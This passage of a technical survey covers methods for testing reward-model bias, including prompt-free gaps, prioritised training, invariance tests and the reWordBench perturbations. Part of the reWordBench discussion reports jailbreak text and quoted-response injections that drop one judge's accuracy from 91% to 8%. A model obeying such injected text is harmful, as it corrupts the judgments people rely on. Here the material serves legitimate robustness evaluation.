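- The *prompt-free* choice uses $\delta$.
- The *prompt-related* choice uses $\gamma(x)$.

The first condition is that the prompt-related choice shares no information with the averaged choice, so knowing which response $\gamma$ favours doesn't help predict which response the model prefers on average. The second is that the prompt-free choice shares as much information with the averaged choice as with the full choice, so $\delta$ contains nothing about the model's preferences that averaging over prompts would remove.

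These conditions have a useless solution in which $\gamma$ is always $+\infty$ and $\delta$ is always $-\infty$. Both choices are then constant, so they share no information with anything. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues also require the prompt-related choice to be as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset.

They prove that the second condition holds whenever $\delta$ comes from a score that depends only on the response. They also prove that a split meets every requirement if, for each pair of responses,

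$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - \delta)\big] = \tfrac12.$$

So $\delta$ is the number which, when subtracted from every gap, leaves a preference that favours neither response on average.

This solution is optimal, but not uniquely so. The conditions concern averages over the whole dataset, so they would also hold if the remaining preference averaged 0.6 on some pairs and 0.4 on others, provided that this variation was unrelated to which response the model prefers on average. Balancing every pair separately is therefore an extra choice, though a natural one. With two equally weighted prompts, this balancing gives exactly the half-sum $u$, because the remaining gaps are $v$ and $-v$, and $\sigma(v) + \sigma(-v) = 1$. For the child and the specialist, with gaps of 1 and 2, $\delta$ is 1.5 as before.

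### Finding the prompt-free gap by binary search

Suppose the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 4, 1 and 1. Then $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{\sigma(4-\delta) + 2\,\sigma(1-\delta)}{3} = \frac12.$$

The left side falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so a binary search will find the answer. Mao and colleagues start with the widest interval the reward model's range allows. If scores lie between −4 and 4, every gap lies between −8 and 8. At each step they compute the average at the midpoint. If the average is above one half, $\delta$ is larger than the midpoint, so they keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise they keep the lower half.

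| Interval | Midpoint | Average of $\sigma(\text{gap} - \text{midpoint})$ |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to 8 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.75 | 0.52 |

After 11 steps the interval is less than 0.01 wide, and $\delta$ is about 1.84. The prompt-related gaps are 2.16, −0.84 and −0.84. The reward model scores the first response higher under all three prompts, but the prompt-related part of the reward slightly favors the other response under the second and third.

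The method needs no additional model, but the reward model must score both responses under every sampled prompt and repeat this as training changes the scores.

### Why the plain average won't do

The plain average of 4, 1 and 1 is 2, close to 1.84. Mao and colleagues reject the plain average for two reasons. The first is that a few extreme scores can dominate it. In their example, one response wins by a million points under 0.1% of prompts and loses by 1 point under all the others. Its average margin is a win of about 999 points, although it loses almost every time. The balancing rule gives a $\delta$ of about −1, which matches the usual 1-point loss.

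Because $\sigma$ never exceeds 1, the rule limits how much an extreme gap on any one prompt can affect $\delta$. If the gap of 4 in the earlier example grew to 40, the plain average would rise from 2 to 14, but $\delta$ would rise only from 1.84 to 2.10.

Their second reason is that scores under different prompts aren't comparable, because each score includes its prompt's offset, $a(x)$. This is a weak objection to averaging *gaps*, because the offset cancels within each gap. It matters only if someone averages each response's scores separately, over different prompts.

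A drawback of the balancing rule is that its gaps don't add up. Suppose A beats B by 4, 1 and 1 under three prompts, and B beats C by 1, 4 and 1. Each comparison has a $\delta$ of 1.84, for a total of 3.68. But A beats C by 5, 5 and 2, which gives a $\delta$ of 4.16. No set of fixed scores for A, B and C could produce all three numbers, although the theory assumes that such scores exist. This does no harm when each response appears in only one pair, as in most preference data.

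### Which prompts count

The average has to run over some set of prompts, and the answer can depend heavily on which. Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by the probability that it is the one behind these two responses. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x \mid y_1, y_2) \;\propto\; P(x)\,P(y_1, y_2 \mid x).$$

They draw prompts at random from the dataset to account for $P(x)$, then weight each one by how likely it is to lead to the two responses. If the developer has the generator that wrote the responses, they calculate this likelihood by multiplying the generator's probabilities for each token. Otherwise, they approximate it by giving the original prompt a weight of $p$ and each of the other $K-1$ prompts a weight of $(1-p)/(K-1)$.

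Here is the same example again, with a gap of 4 under the original prompt and 1 under the two others:

| Weight on the original prompt | $\delta$ | Prompt-related gap under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/3 | 1.84 | 2.16 |
| 1/2 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 3.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. If only the original prompt is plausible, the model's entire preference counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate, since they assume that the preference doesn't depend on the prompt when there is no other plausible prompt to test it with.

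That may be a reasonable, cautious way to choose training data, but it can be badly wrong as a description of the reward model. For example, a worked solution to a maths problem often fits only one problem. Even if a reward model checked every number in the solution against that problem, this method would still classify its whole preference as independent of the prompt.

Using the generator's exact probabilities makes this outcome likely. Suppose each response is 100 tokens long and each token is, on average, 10% more probable under the original prompt than under some other one. Over the two responses' 200 tokens, the original prompt becomes $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as likely as the other. It will get practically all the weight unless the sample includes a near-paraphrase of it.

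The approximation avoids this by giving some weight to unrelated prompts. But then, as with the random-prompt swap, part of the average comes from prompts for which neither response is useful. Mao and colleagues leave both $p$ and $K$ out of their list of method-specific settings, and they don't test how much their results depend on $p$.

It would be better to use prompts written for the purpose, such as the tailored requests in *RMGAP*, which are all realistic. But someone would still have to decide how common each kind of request is. If specialists sent 90% of the prompts in the earlier example, $\delta$ would be 1.9 instead of 1.5.

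### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use $\delta$ to decide which pairs a reward model should train on. Let each gap now be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the sum $\delta + \gamma$ upward without regard to which part grows. They want $\gamma$ to grow and $\delta$ to stay near zero, so they train as follows:

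1. Draw a pair and compute $\delta$ with the current reward model.
2. If $\delta$ is below a threshold, add the pair to the batch. If not, put it back in the dataset, up to a limited number of times.
3. When the batch is full, update the reward model with the ordinary loss.
4. Sort the values of $\delta$ from this step into two clusters, and move the threshold part of the way toward the boundary between them.

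A "small" gap means a low value, including negative ones, so a pair with a $\delta$ of −3 has priority over one with a $\delta$ of 0. When $\delta$ is negative, the model has a fixed preference for the response that the annotator rejected. Training can improve the model by either weakening that preference or strengthening $\gamma$. If $\delta$ is strongly positive, training might only strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt. If $\gamma$ is also large, the loss is already close to zero and there is little left to learn.

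Li and colleagues' reweighting method also gives more weight to pairs that a response-only preference ranks incorrectly, but it needs a second model to find them.

Wrong labels are a problem for this kind of method. If an annotator clicked on the incoherent response by mistake, $\delta$ will be negative and the pair will get priority. Li and colleagues' weights partly protect against this, but the threshold does not.

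The threshold can also exclude useful pairs. For example, if a pair has a $\delta$ of 3 and a $\gamma$ of −3, the model's use of the prompt favours the wrong response. The total gap is 0, so ordinary training would make a large update. Prioritised training excludes the pair, at least until $\delta$ falls or the threshold rises.

### Tests with a known length preference

To check whether the split finds a known bias, Mao and colleagues built two datasets from SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each.

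In the first dataset, the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs and shorter in 20%. Under ordinary training, $\delta$ rose quickly for the pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the others, as expected if the model was learning to prefer length. Under prioritised training, $\delta$ ended up centred near zero across the pairs, and the prompt-related gaps were positive. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point over three runs. The improvement is real, but both models are poor. Guessing would score 50%, and both models scored only about 30% on the Chat Hard category.

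The second dataset, described earlier, includes copied pairs with an added length instruction that reverses the label. Prioritised training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 51.6%, nearly matching training on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues explain that their method favoured the original pairs, which are harder to learn than the copies.

So on RewardBench, the method limited the damage from the added pairs but got no benefit from them. That is a little disappointing, since the loss can penalize a context-independent preference only if the data include pairs whose labels reverse. The added pairs may still have helped in a way that RewardBench isn't designed to test. In the paper's plots, both the original and the copied pairs ended up with mostly positive prompt-related gaps, which suggests that the model learned to use the length instruction.

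Mao and colleagues also simulated a reward that multiplies its two parts instead of adding them. One part is a quality score that depends on the prompt, and the other is the response's length relative to the average. The quality score is 1.0 for the better response and 0.1 for the worse one, plus noise. Their method still tended to give a lower $\delta$ to pairs with a shorter chosen response, with some exceptions.

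Without noise, for example, the reward gap between a response of twice the average length and one of average length is $2(1.0) - 0.1 = 1.9$ under a prompt where the long response is better, and $2(0.1) - 1.0 = -0.8$ under a prompt where the short one is better. With the two prompts weighted equally, $\delta$ is 0.55 and the prompt-related gaps are 1.35 and −1.35. If both responses were of average length, the prompt-related gaps would be 0.9 and −0.9, so length has made the "prompt-related" part 50% larger. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the split can be inaccurate when the reward isn't additive, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a corrected reward. Choosing training pairs requires only a rough ordering by $\delta$.

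### Results on ordinary preference data

They then compared prioritised training with ordinary training and with RRM, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench over three runs. RLHFlow refers here to 300,000 comparisons sampled from a larger mixture of public datasets.

| Base model and data | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
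| Llama-3 8B, RLHFlow | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, RLHFlow | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3 8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

These gains are large compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.01 to 0.04. For the Llama model trained on RLHFlow, accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on Safety, from 0.78 to 0.89 on Reasoning and from 0.50 to 0.59 on Chat Hard. Mao and colleagues reported the best of the settings they tried, but that selection can't explain much of the gain, because with Llama on SHP even the worst of four combinations of clustering method and threshold update averaged 0.70.

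An accuracy of 0.82 is not high in absolute terms, since *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench. The table is still informative because the three methods start from the same base model and data.

Mao and colleagues attribute their advantage over RRM to training only on real preference pairs. RRM trains on mismatched prompts and responses, while they use the mismatches only for measurement. They may be right, but some of the gain could come from concentrating on difficult pairs. Testing this requires a control that prioritizes pairs with a small *total* gap without splitting the reward, which is what their method becomes when $p = 1$. They mention this simpler approach but don't include it in the comparison.

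The reward models trained on SHP also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator. Using them to select the best of 32 responses gave a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval-2, compared with 41.1% for RRM and 35.8% for ordinary training. Using the reward models to choose pairs for direct preference optimization gave win rates of 40.6%, 39.5% and 30.5%, respectively. The difference between 40.6% and 39.5% is too small to separate the first two methods, given standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6.

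### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues use the decoder mentioned earlier to reward responses that reveal what their prompt asked for, rather than limiting how much the response alone contributes to the reward.

The decoder begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's internal activity with a few active features. It represents each response by 192 features. A linear map then uses these features to predict the prompt's representation inside Llama-3-8B. The training data has 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different large models. The responses to one prompt should share its intent but differ in style, so these differences should average out.

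The extra responses seem to help. The decoder favoured an original response over a restyled version in 87.7% of cases with them and 79.3% without them. Training on 80,000 prompts with one response each gave 83.3%, so varied responses to the same prompt helped more than additional prompts.

To train a reward model, let $s$ be the decoder's squared error for a response, so that a lower $s$ means a better match. The new loss for a pair is

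$$-\log \sigma\big([r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)] + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big).$$

Suppose the reward gap is 1, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.31. If the chosen response matches the prompt better and the second term is −1, the loss rises to 0.69 and the update becomes stronger. If the chosen response matches the prompt worse and the second term is +1, the loss falls to 0.13. A reward model that fits this loss perfectly would output the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

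The published constants seem inconsistent with this formula. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000, and the extra term applies unless the chosen response's error is higher by more than 0.005. Just below that cutoff, the term would add 320 points to a gap that is normally a few points. Perhaps the code scales the errors in a way not shown in the formula.

On RewardBench, the share of pairs that this model ranked correctly rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for RRM. For the two-billion-parameter version, it rose from 72.46% to 74.54%, below RRM's 75.51%. Safety accuracy fell for both sizes, from 89.7% to 88.2% and from 83.2% to 79.1%, respectively. The cutoff is meant to protect refusals, which can look off-topic, but it evidently doesn't protect all of them.

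More direct evidence comes from rewritten responses. With the decoder's signal, the 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version to a slightly off-topic one 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%. In a comparison of longer and shorter versions of the same content, the result rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, where 50% means indifference to length. The signal had a smaller effect on selecting the best of eight responses, where the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

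The error isn't a pure measure of fit to the prompt, however. If $p(y)$ is the prompt representation that the decoder predicts from response $y$, and $x$ is the true one, then

$$s(x,y) = \lVert p(y) \rVert^2 - 2\,p(y)\cdot x + \lVert x \rVert^2.$$

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The first term depends only on the response, so some responses receive a higher penalty whatever the prompt is. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the error and response length, so this penalty at least doesn't seem to bring back a length preference.

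A response can also match the prompt well without being a good answer, and Lu and colleagues warn that their signal may reward one that is on topic but false. The decoder can't tell chosen responses from rejected ones, so nearly everything about quality beyond the match to the prompt still has to come from the preference labels.

Their decoder is also relevant to the choice of prompts in Mao and colleagues' method. The more accurately a prompt can be recovered from its response, the fewer other prompts are plausible, and the closer $\delta$ is to the whole gap.

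### Preferences that should ignore the prompt

Like the half-sum, the prompt-free gap includes legitimate preferences, such as one for coherent text over gibberish, so a large gap is not necessarily the strong "prejudice" that Mao and colleagues describe. A reward model that needed the prompt to choose between coherent text and gibberish would be a worse model.

Some evaluations deliberately ask for judgments of the response alone. The fluency test in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs a language model to compare two responses without penalising either for being off topic or false, unless this makes the text less fluent. A judge that followed these instructions perfectly would have no prompt-related gap.

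Preference data often mixes context-independent preferences that are usually legitimate, such as those based on grammar, with ones that usually aren't, such as those based on length. *Beyond Correctness* removes differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length from its benchmark of writing preferences. Reward models that output a score, like those discussed here, got only 52.7% right on it. This low score doesn't show how much the models rely on grammar or length, because judging creative writing is also a different task from most of RewardBench.

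This problem is fairly minor for prioritised training, which postpones pairs with a large positive $\delta$ but doesn't penalise the preference. A model that already ranks coherent text above gibberish can therefore keep doing so. A method that pushed every prompt-free gap to zero would remove that preference too.

Deciding whether a reward model's $\delta$ is too high or too low requires a reference value, and the best candidate is the prompt-free gap in human choices. Suppose people see the same two responses under the child's prompt and the specialist's, and choose B 20% and 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these percentages correspond to gaps of −1.39 and 1.39, which average to a human $\delta$ of 0, so the reward model's 1.5 is too high. If A instead contains an invented dosage, and people choose B 90% and 95% of the time, the human $\delta$ is about 2.6, and a reward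 model with a $\delta$ of 1.5 has too weak a fixed preference for B. This comparison would require several people to judge the same pair under more than one prompt, which ordinary preference data almost never includes.

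## Changing the context so that the preferred response should stay the same

A tester can change the context in a way that shouldn't matter and check whether the model's preference stays the same. For example, the model should still rank a response with an accurate drug dosage above one with an invented dosage if the user misspells "dosage" or pastes in an irrelevant web link.

This kind of test also guards against overinterpreting a context swap. If a reward model's preference changes along with the prompt, the model may have understood the new prompt, or it may just be unstable. Suppose a reward model picks the first response when the prompt has an even number of letters and the second when the number is odd. About half of all edits to the prompt would change its preference, even though that preference has nothing to do with what the prompt says.

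### Why an invariance test needs a companion

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) defines an *invariance test* as one in which the tester changes the input in a way that preserves the correct answer and expects the model's prediction to stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, such as the context swap, the tester makes a change that should change the answer in a particular way.

For a reward model, let $\Delta(x)$ again be the reward gap between two responses in context $x$, and let $\tilde x$ be the context after an irrelevant edit. The *disturbance rate* is the fraction of $N$ pairs on which the preference changes:

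$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\Delta_i(\tilde x_i) \neq \operatorname{sign}\Delta_i(x_i)\big].$$

Lower scores are better on an invariance test, and a reward model that ignores the prompt scores a perfect 0. The test should therefore be paired with one where the preference should change.

The edit also has to be actually irrelevant to which response is better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which considers edits to the responses, requires that people still prefer the same response after the edit. It counts a reward model as unstable on a pair if any such edit flips the model's preference. This standard is demanding because a tester who tries enough rewordings will probably find one that flips it. The disturbance rate instead measures how often a typical edit flips the preference.

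### The Misleading-Image Stress Test

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an irrelevant image biases a judge toward the meaning it depicts. The study used 200 English sentences, each containing an expression that can be figurative or literal, such as "kick the bucket". Half used the expression figuratively and half literally. Each sentence came with an *aligned* image showing the intended meaning, a *misleading* image showing the other meaning, or no image.

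Thirteen vision-language models acted as judges and gave each expression one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. The guidelines required them to decide from the sentence alone, so no image should have changed any label. In the main version, the prompt also included a paragraph with an instruction not to use the image. As a control, the researchers kept the image and deleted only that paragraph.

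The table shows the percentage of labels that changed, averaged over four prompt styles. The images affected GPT-5.2 the least and Qwen2-VL-7B the most.

| Change to the input | All 13 judges | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned image added | 20.5 | 10.0 | 42.2 |
| Misleading image added | 19.4 | 9.1 | 39.6 |
| Instruction deleted, image kept | 11.6 | 7.7 | 29.3 |

For every judge, adding either an aligned or a misleading image changed more labels than deleting the instruction did. The misleading images changed slightly fewer labels than the aligned ones. If the judges had been using what the images showed, the misleading images should have changed more, because the aligned ones only confirm what the sentence already says.

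In 17.1% of cases (1,776 of 10,400), a judge gave the same sentence different labels with the two images. Only 37% of those changes were toward the misleading image's meaning, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The choice of image affects the individual labels a judge gives. Replacing one image with the other, with the same prompt, changed nearly as many labels as adding an image in the first place. Omar and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that the presence of an image affects the judge but the choice of image doesn't.

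The 37% is also oddly low. Of all labels, 6.3% moved toward the misleading image's meaning and 10.8% moved away from it. The figure was below 50% for 11 of the 13 judges, so they seem to get a little information from the image and then shift their labels away from its meaning. In an appendix, Omar and colleagues call this suppression. They report the same pattern with a prompt that never mentioned the image, so the instruction to ignore it doesn't seem to have caused the judges to overcorrect.

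Still, most of the changes look like disturbance, and many were also minor. Seven of the judges agreed with human annotators well enough to pass a test for replacing one, at least in some configurations. Among these seven, 71% of the changes between the two images did not switch a judgment between figurative and literal.

These rates can't be compared with a human rate, because each annotator saw each sentence only once. The researchers also switched off the judges' reasoning modes, and judges that reason at length before answering might be more consistent.

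### Why total accuracy hides the changes

The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators 54.4% of the time with no image, 53.7% with an aligned image and 54.7% with a misleading one. From these totals alone, the images appear to have made little difference.

Overall agreement barely changes because gains and losses cancel, as can also happen when images are removed from a reward model's input. Adding the aligned image changed 20.5% of labels but lowered agreement with people by only 0.7 points. As many as 10.6% of labels could therefore have stopped matching human judgments while 9.9% started matching them. The real values are probably lower, since a label can also change from one wrong answer to another.

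The correct label is the same with and without the image, so whenever a judge gives two different labels, at least one is wrong. A change therefore indicates a problem even when it corrects a wrong label. A developer who used the judge's labels as training data would get about as many errors with the image as without it, but on different sentences.

Omar and colleagues do not include a companion test in which the label should change. They acknowledge this and note that a judge could pass their test without reading its input. A companion test would be easy to build, since their source has a figurative and a literal sentence for every expression and they used only one of the two.

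### Rewording prompts and responses

Reward models also change their preferences when the wording changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to items from RewardBench and tested 11 reward models on the transformed items. Each transformation is meant to preserve which response is better. Eight alter only the prompt, five alter only the responses, and 15 alter both.

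The table gives percent accuracy for one open model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Where a row covers several transformations, their number is in brackets.

| Altered text | Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Better response quoted above or below the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it (2) | 91 | 82, 83 |
| Prompt | Letters shifted 13 or 2 places in the alphabet (2) | 91 | 66, 60 |
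| Prompt | "Jailbreak" text urging the model to drop its rules (4) | 91 | 87 to 95 |
| Both | Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 | 92 |
| Both | Spaces around punctuation | 92 | 91 |
| Both | Random Twitter handle or web link (2) | 92 | 90, 89 |
| Both | Empty phrases such as "and true is true" | 92 | 85 |
| Both | Paraphrase by a language model | 91 | 75 |
| Both | Translation into Spanish and back | 90 | 75 |
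| Both | Conversion to speech and back | 91 | 77 |
| Both | Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 | 59 |
| Both | Misspellings of five kinds (5) | 91 | 84 to 88 |
| Both | One word deleted | 91 | 89 |
| Responses | Python code compressed | 93 | 91 |
| Responses | Comment "bad" on every line of both responses | 93 | 93 |
| Responses | Comment "bad" on the better code, "good" on the worse | 93 | 22 |
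| Responses | Code from the other response added where it never runs | 93 | 15 |
| Responses | Formats of the final answers exchanged (mathematics) | 95 | 73 |

The fall from 95% to 73% comes from a formatting pattern in RewardBench. In its math items, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the prompt unchanged, so the drop shows that the model prefers a feature of the response, not that its judgments are unstable when the context changes. A model that judged by format alone would have dropped from 100% to 0%, so this model relied only partly on format.

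When a transformation alters both the prompt and the responses, as paraphrasing does, we can't tell which change caused a drop in accuracy. Only the eight prompt transformations isolate the context, and some of those are not clean invariance tests. One of them encodes the prompt with a shifted alphabet and explains the cipher with an example. A reward model that can't decode the cipher effectively has no prompt, so this test is closer to deleting the context. Another model, GRM-Llama3-8B, fell from 92% accuracy to 28% and 19% on the two ciphers, far below chance. Perhaps it mostly prefers the wrong response when it can't read the prompt, or perhaps the garbled text itself misleads it.

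Quoting the better response in the prompt is also a debatable test. One reward model fell from 87% to 44% when the quotation came first, but an answer that repeats text the user just said to ignore might reasonably look worse.

The jailbreak texts cause the clearest failures, because a refusal should remain the better response to a dangerous request however the user presents it. One of these texts lowered Self-taught-evaluator-Llama-3.1-70B's score from 91% to 8%. The score of a model that ignored the prompt wouldn't have changed, so the drop shows that the prompt strongly affected this judge's choices and made them worse.

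### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with a human rating $s$, and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions, with $\alpha = 10$ in most experiments. Only the responses are paraphrased. Paraphrasing the prompts as well gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

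The table compares this model with one trained without the second term. The "altered" columns give average accuracy over the transformations.

| Category | Original items, standard | Original items, with penalty | Altered items, standard | Altered items, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
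| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy on altered items shrank by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items. On Safety, the model with the penalty did worse on both versions, yet the gap between them still shrank. Accuracy on altered items is therefore a better guide than the size of the drop, and it rose by about four points in the other three categories.

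The penalty also helped with some changes to the prompt. When the better response appeared above the prompt, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 65.8%, although training included no reworded prompts. Perhaps the model had learned to depend less on exact word matches between the prompt and the response. But a scorer that uses only the response can satisfy the second term perfectly, so the penalty does not push a model to start using its context.

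A generator that used the new model to choose among 64 responses, or was trained on such choices, won up to 59% of the time against the same setup with the standard model. When Wu and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 52% to 58% with one language model as judge and 47% to 54% with another. These results are weak evidence of better responses because each comparison had only 100 to 250 pairs.

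### Identity prefixes

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short statement such as "I am a woman." affects a reward model's preferences when placed at the start of the response, not the prompt. To measure *auto-influence*, they compared two copies of one response that differed only in the prefix and recorded how far the preference for one copy departed from 50%. To measure *cross-influence*, they added prefixes to the better and worse responses of an ordinary pair and recorded the change in accuracy.

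For a Llama 2 model trained on legal advice from Reddit, the copy beginning "I am a woman." beat the copy with no prefix 98.8% of the time. This does not necessarily mean the prefix had a large effect, because the copies are otherwise identical and even a tiny bonus for the prefix would decide nearly every comparison.

Cross-influence gives a better idea of the size of the prefix's effect. Without prefixes, the model's accuracy was 79%. It fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse response had the prefix, rose by 9 when only the better one did, and changed by 0.1 when both did. The prefix therefore acts much like a fixed bonus to the score of any response that contains it, and the bonus is large enough to change some of the model's preferences.

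The preference seems to come mainly from the training data. The base models favoured different prefixes, but after training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "I am a woman." over the other gender prefixes. With Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the responses, the models tended to prefer no gender prefix at all. Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect on accuracy by adding three copies of each training item with random prefixes and the original label, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

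In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt instead and found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gives the same response a higher score if the prompt describes a white or male person. This bonus was larger for responses that a language model had written for those prompts, so the demographic details must also affect how the model compares responses. If the bonus had been equal for every response, it could have belonged entirely to $a(x)$ and been harmless.

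### Telling a systematic shift from noise

If a reward model does slightly worse on 100 altered items, the tester may just have drawn an unlucky sample. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, offer a statistical procedure for this problem:

1. For each pair, compute the Bradley-Terry probability $M_i = \sigma(\text{gap})$ that the model assigns to the better response. Compute it again after the alteration, and call it $M_i'$.
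2. Take the difference $d_i = M_i - M_i'$, which is positive if the model has become less confident in the right answer. Divide the average difference by its standard error to get a test statistic $t$.
3. Flip the sign of each $d_i$ at random and recompute $t$. Repeat this $B$ times, and let $c$ be the number of times the result is at least as large as the original.
4. Compute the p-value, $p = (c+1)/(B+1)$, and the effect size $e$, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.
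5. Report a vulnerability only if $p$ is below the chosen significance level and $e$ is above a margin that the tester considers tolerable.

Step 3 distinguishes a shift from noise. If the alteration has no systematic effect, a pair is as likely to gain a given amount of confidence as to lose it, so flipping the signs of the differences should not systematically change the result. Suppose confidence falls on all eight pairs in a small test. Of the 256 possible patterns of signs, only the original has every difference positive, so the fall is unlikely to be luck. If 3 of 999 random patterns show at least as large a fall as the original, $p$ is 4/1000, or 0.004.

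Zang and colleagues applied this to 26 reward models with ten alterations, five to the prompt and five to the responses. That makes 260 tests on each dataset, and at a 5% threshold about 13 of them would give false alarms if no alteration had any effect. They therefore control the expected share of false alarms with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that adjusts each test's threshold according to how likely a real effect seems.

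On chat items, changing the responses reduced more models' confidence than changing the prompt did. Confidence fell significantly for 22 of the 26 models when the responses were in another language and for 20 when synonyms replaced key words. An irrelevant web link in the prompt affected 13 models, and extra quotation marks affected only two. The drop after translation isn't clearly a flaw, because a judge might reasonably be less sure which response is better if neither is in the user's language.

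The effect size can also be misleading, because it is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If an alteration lowers confidence by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effect size is 1, even though so small a change would rarely flip a preference.

A more serious limitation is that the procedure tests only for a fall in average confidence. If a web link raises confidence by 0.3 on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average difference is zero and the reward model passes, although the link may have reversed many of its preferences. The image test showed this kind of movement in both directions. The procedure also misses rises in average confidence. For one Skywork model, adding structure to the responses gave an effect size of −0.489, larger in magnitude than most of the falls that the procedure flagged. Reporting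 the disturbance rate alongside the p-value would reveal both kinds of change when they alter preferences.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether their measure predicts problems when a reward model is used to train a generator. They took five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one generator on clean data and one on altered data. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the generator trained on altered data beat the one trained on clean data (a rank correlation of −0.881). This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to give a stronger correlation than choosing them at random.

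### Combining the two kinds of test

A context swap measures whether a preference reverses when it should, and an invariance test measures whether it holds still when it should. Together they give four outcomes:

| Reverses when it should | Holds still when it should | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the context and disregards what doesn't matter. |
| Yes | No | The context may inform the model, but irrelevant changes disturb it, and some correct reversals may be luck. |
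| No | Yes | The preference is independent of the context, or too strong for the context to override. |
| No | No | The context disturbs the model without informing it. |

A change in the wrong direction counts as a failure to reverse. The third outcome looks excellent in an invariance test, and the fourth can be mistaken for attention to the prompt if the tester records only whether the preference changed.

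Both results are rates, so it helps to compare them. Among the pairs that a reward model originally ranked correctly, a relevant change to the context might flip 45% and an irrelevant change 20%. Perhaps 25 points of the 45% then reflect the model's use of information in the context, and the rest reflect general instability. For the letter-counting model, both rates would be about 50%, so the difference would be about zero.

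This comparison is fair only if the two kinds of change are about equally large. Replacing an entire prompt will disturb an unstable model more than adding a space, whether or not the model uses the meaning of either change. One possible solution comes from Demir and colleagues, who built a dataset for testing generators. It contains about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, each labelled according to whether the difference should matter. For example, changing "man" to "woman" shouldn't affect advice about a parking fine, but it should affect advice about cancer screening. The same edit can therefore be used in both tests.

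Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, ran both kinds of test on four language models acting as judges, but they edited the responses, not the context. Some edits reversed the correct verdict, while others changed only the layout, wording or length. They also measured how much each judge's verdicts varied when the inputs were identical. No judge was reliable on every benchmark. But most of the tests used only ten items, so a single item moves a score by ten points, and the scores are too coarse to place a judge confidently in one of the four rows.

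## Finding the response features that decide the score

When a reward model prefers the same response in every context, a developer still has to find out what it prefers about that response. The most direct method is to hold the context fixed, edit one feature of the response, such as its length or its jargon, and measure how the score changes. For a context $x$, a response $y$ and an edited version $y'$, the effect of the edit is

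$$e(x) = r(x,y') - r(x,y).$$

A positive effect isn't necessarily a flaw, so the tester also needs to know which version people prefer.

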